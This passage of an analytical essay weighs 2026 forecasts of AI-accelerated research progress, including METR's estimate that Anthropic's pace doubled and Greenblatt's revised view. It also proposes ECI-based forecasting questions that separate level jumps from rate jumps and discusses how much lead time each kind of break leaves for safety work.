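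Greenblatt's forecast was about the rate of progress itself. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. At the start of April, he estimated in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. He estimated that it made overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, partly because he thought better algorithms provided perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress.

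METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help, so the help made progress about 1.7 times as fast. On Greenblatt's accounting, in which algorithms provide 70% of progress, the help would have to make algorithmic progress about twice as fast. Either AI's help grew a great deal after April, or bottlenecks limited it less than he thought. METR's public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

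Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and considers METR's findings a large update towards superintelligence within one to two years. The published scores alone would not justify such a strong verdict. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run and should count as a one-off jump, which leaves progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact.

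An error like Greenblatt's is also hard to detect from outside. On an index that normally rises by 10 points a year, speed-ups of 1.3× and 1.7× differ by 4 points after one year, which is no more than the typical scatter in the earlier example. The error becomes important if the faster pace lasts or causes further speed-ups.

*METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 post that expected the fast pace to be temporary, went wrong in another way, by greatly overestimating how capable AI would have to be to start changing the rate of progress. It suggested that if progress did not slow down, models in early 2028 would handle tasks that take people six months, and that this would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. Anthropic seems to have come close to doubling its research speed in 2026, with models whose measured horizons were far shorter.

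A scenario can even overestimate the level while underestimating the rate. In October, Todd reported that events had moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*. In November, the AI Futures Project concluded that if METR was right, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of that scenario. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had given the acceleration seen in 2026 only about a 4% chance.

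Forecasters' failure to anticipate changes in the rate of progress therefore explains part of the record, most clearly in Todd's hedge and Cotra's January forecast. The largest misses were in mathematics, and they happened more because forecasters used the wrong curve and were mistaken about which abilities would be hard.

### Writing a question that separates the two

Most questions in these surveys ask for a score on a given date. A high score then counts in the same way whether the cause was a leap or a faster pace. To tell them apart, a question has to compare gains over at least two periods. For example:

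*Will the highest ECI score of any released model rise in 2027, and again in 2028, by at least 1.5 times its average yearly gain between September 2024 and September 2026?*

| Part of the question | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Highest ECI score of any released model |
| Baseline window | September 2024 to September 2026, when the trend for reasoning models rose by about 14 points a year |
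| Slope ratio | 1.5, halfway between no change and a doubling |
| Minimum duration | Two calendar years, each judged separately |
| Data source | Epoch AI, with one version of the index for the whole period |

With a baseline of 14 points a year, the index would need to rise by at least 21 points in both 2027 and 2028. If the rate doubles at the start of 2027, the index rises by 28 points in each year, and the answer is yes. If the index jumps by an extra 14 points in 2027 and then returns to its old rate, it rises by 28 points and then 14, and the answer is no. A separate question can cover level jumps like this one. A doubling that begins in the middle of 2027 would put the first year's rise close to the 21-point threshold, so the same question is also worth asking about 2028 and 2029.

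A ratio halfway between the two cases leaves room for error on both sides. The 90% range for a model's ECI score is often about 5 points wide, so the measured gain between two models has a standard deviation of about 2 points, while the line at 21 is 7 points from either case. Release dates add more noise, because a leading model's gain counts toward the next year if the model comes out in January instead of December.

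The baseline window needs the most care. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, moving the breakpoint from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raises Anthropic's slope ratio from 1.86 to 4.28. If a forecasting question didn't specify the baseline, both yes and no would be defensible answers to whether the company's rate of progress had tripled.

A fixed window can still be ambiguous if it contains an earlier break. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely the rate of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The study illustrated this threshold as three years of past improvement, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year.

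That question is a good model in most respects, because it specifies a ratio and a period that people remember. But the period includes the 2024 break. By Epoch AI's estimates, the ECI rose by an average of about 11.5 points a year over those three years, so tripling that rate means about 34 points a year. This is four times the rate before the break but only 2.2 times the rate after it. A forecaster who imagines the most recent pace tripling would be considering a larger increase than the question specifies.

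If a question uses the ECI, a yes would show faster progress mainly on work that a computer can check. A second question could cover the messier research tasks inside OpenAI that *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* relies on, if OpenAI repeated a fixed sample of them every year. Questions about released models will also resolve late, because some of the scores that persuaded METR came from models that Anthropic had not released.

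Forecasters on the website Metaculus have also considered Christiano's doubling test, which is whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles over one. The question has an unusually clear metric and is useful for judging how fast growth will become. But it cannot separate the two kinds of jump, because the answer can be yes under either a smooth hyperbola or a pair of rate jumps. It also resolves only after output has doubled, too late to help anyone prepare. A companion question could be whether world output will grow about 7.4% a year, twice its average rate since 2000, for three years in a row. That would detect a lasting change long before any doubling, and a one-year leap could not satisfy it.

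### How much time each break leaves

Whether a jump in level or a jump in rate leaves less time depends on how far away the dangerous threshold is. In the two-worlds example, world A reaches a threshold 10 points above the break immediately, while world B takes six months. Both worlds take one year to reach a threshold 20 points above the break. World B, where the rate doubled, reaches any higher threshold sooner.

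How long people take to recognise the break also matters. By the end of year two, a reading of 38 had made the rate jump the more likely explanation. If the dangerous ability lies at 60 points, one year then remains in world B, compared with three in world A. A safeguard that takes two years to build would therefore have to be started by the end of year one in world B. At that point both worlds are up 20 points and no measurement of the index can distinguish them, so anyone who waits to learn which world they are in will start too late if it is world B.

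A continuous takeoff can give later warning than a jump without taking any longer. In the earlier example of smooth acceleration, the index also gains 60 points in three years. But after one year it is only about 3 points above the old trend, which is less than the scatter in a single reading. After two years it is up 33 points and the departure from the trend is clear, but only one year is left.

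Gradual progress offers some protection. Weaker systems appear first, so people can learn from those systems' failures and use the systems to help make the next ones safe. This requires enough calendar time between one system and the next. Rodriguez describes a case in which the first two years' worth of progress takes one year, and the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. Eight years' worth of progress would then fit into less than two years without a break in the curve, and the last step would leave little time to test a model before it helped to build its successor.

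In April 2026, Todd estimated that AI might reach something like human-level general ability and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if the trend continued, or in one to two years if progress was accelerating. After METR's report in November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that matches the best human researchers from about 2030 to 2027, which removed most of the time he had thought was left. Mother Jones reports that the consensus even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI is still that those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

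With such a wide range, the average date is a poor basis for planning. thezvi argues that a plan should work whether the decisive events come as early as 2027 or later. This favours starting early on work with a long lead time, such as protecting models from theft, because the protection will still be useful if AI arrives late, and a developer that waits may not have time to finish it.
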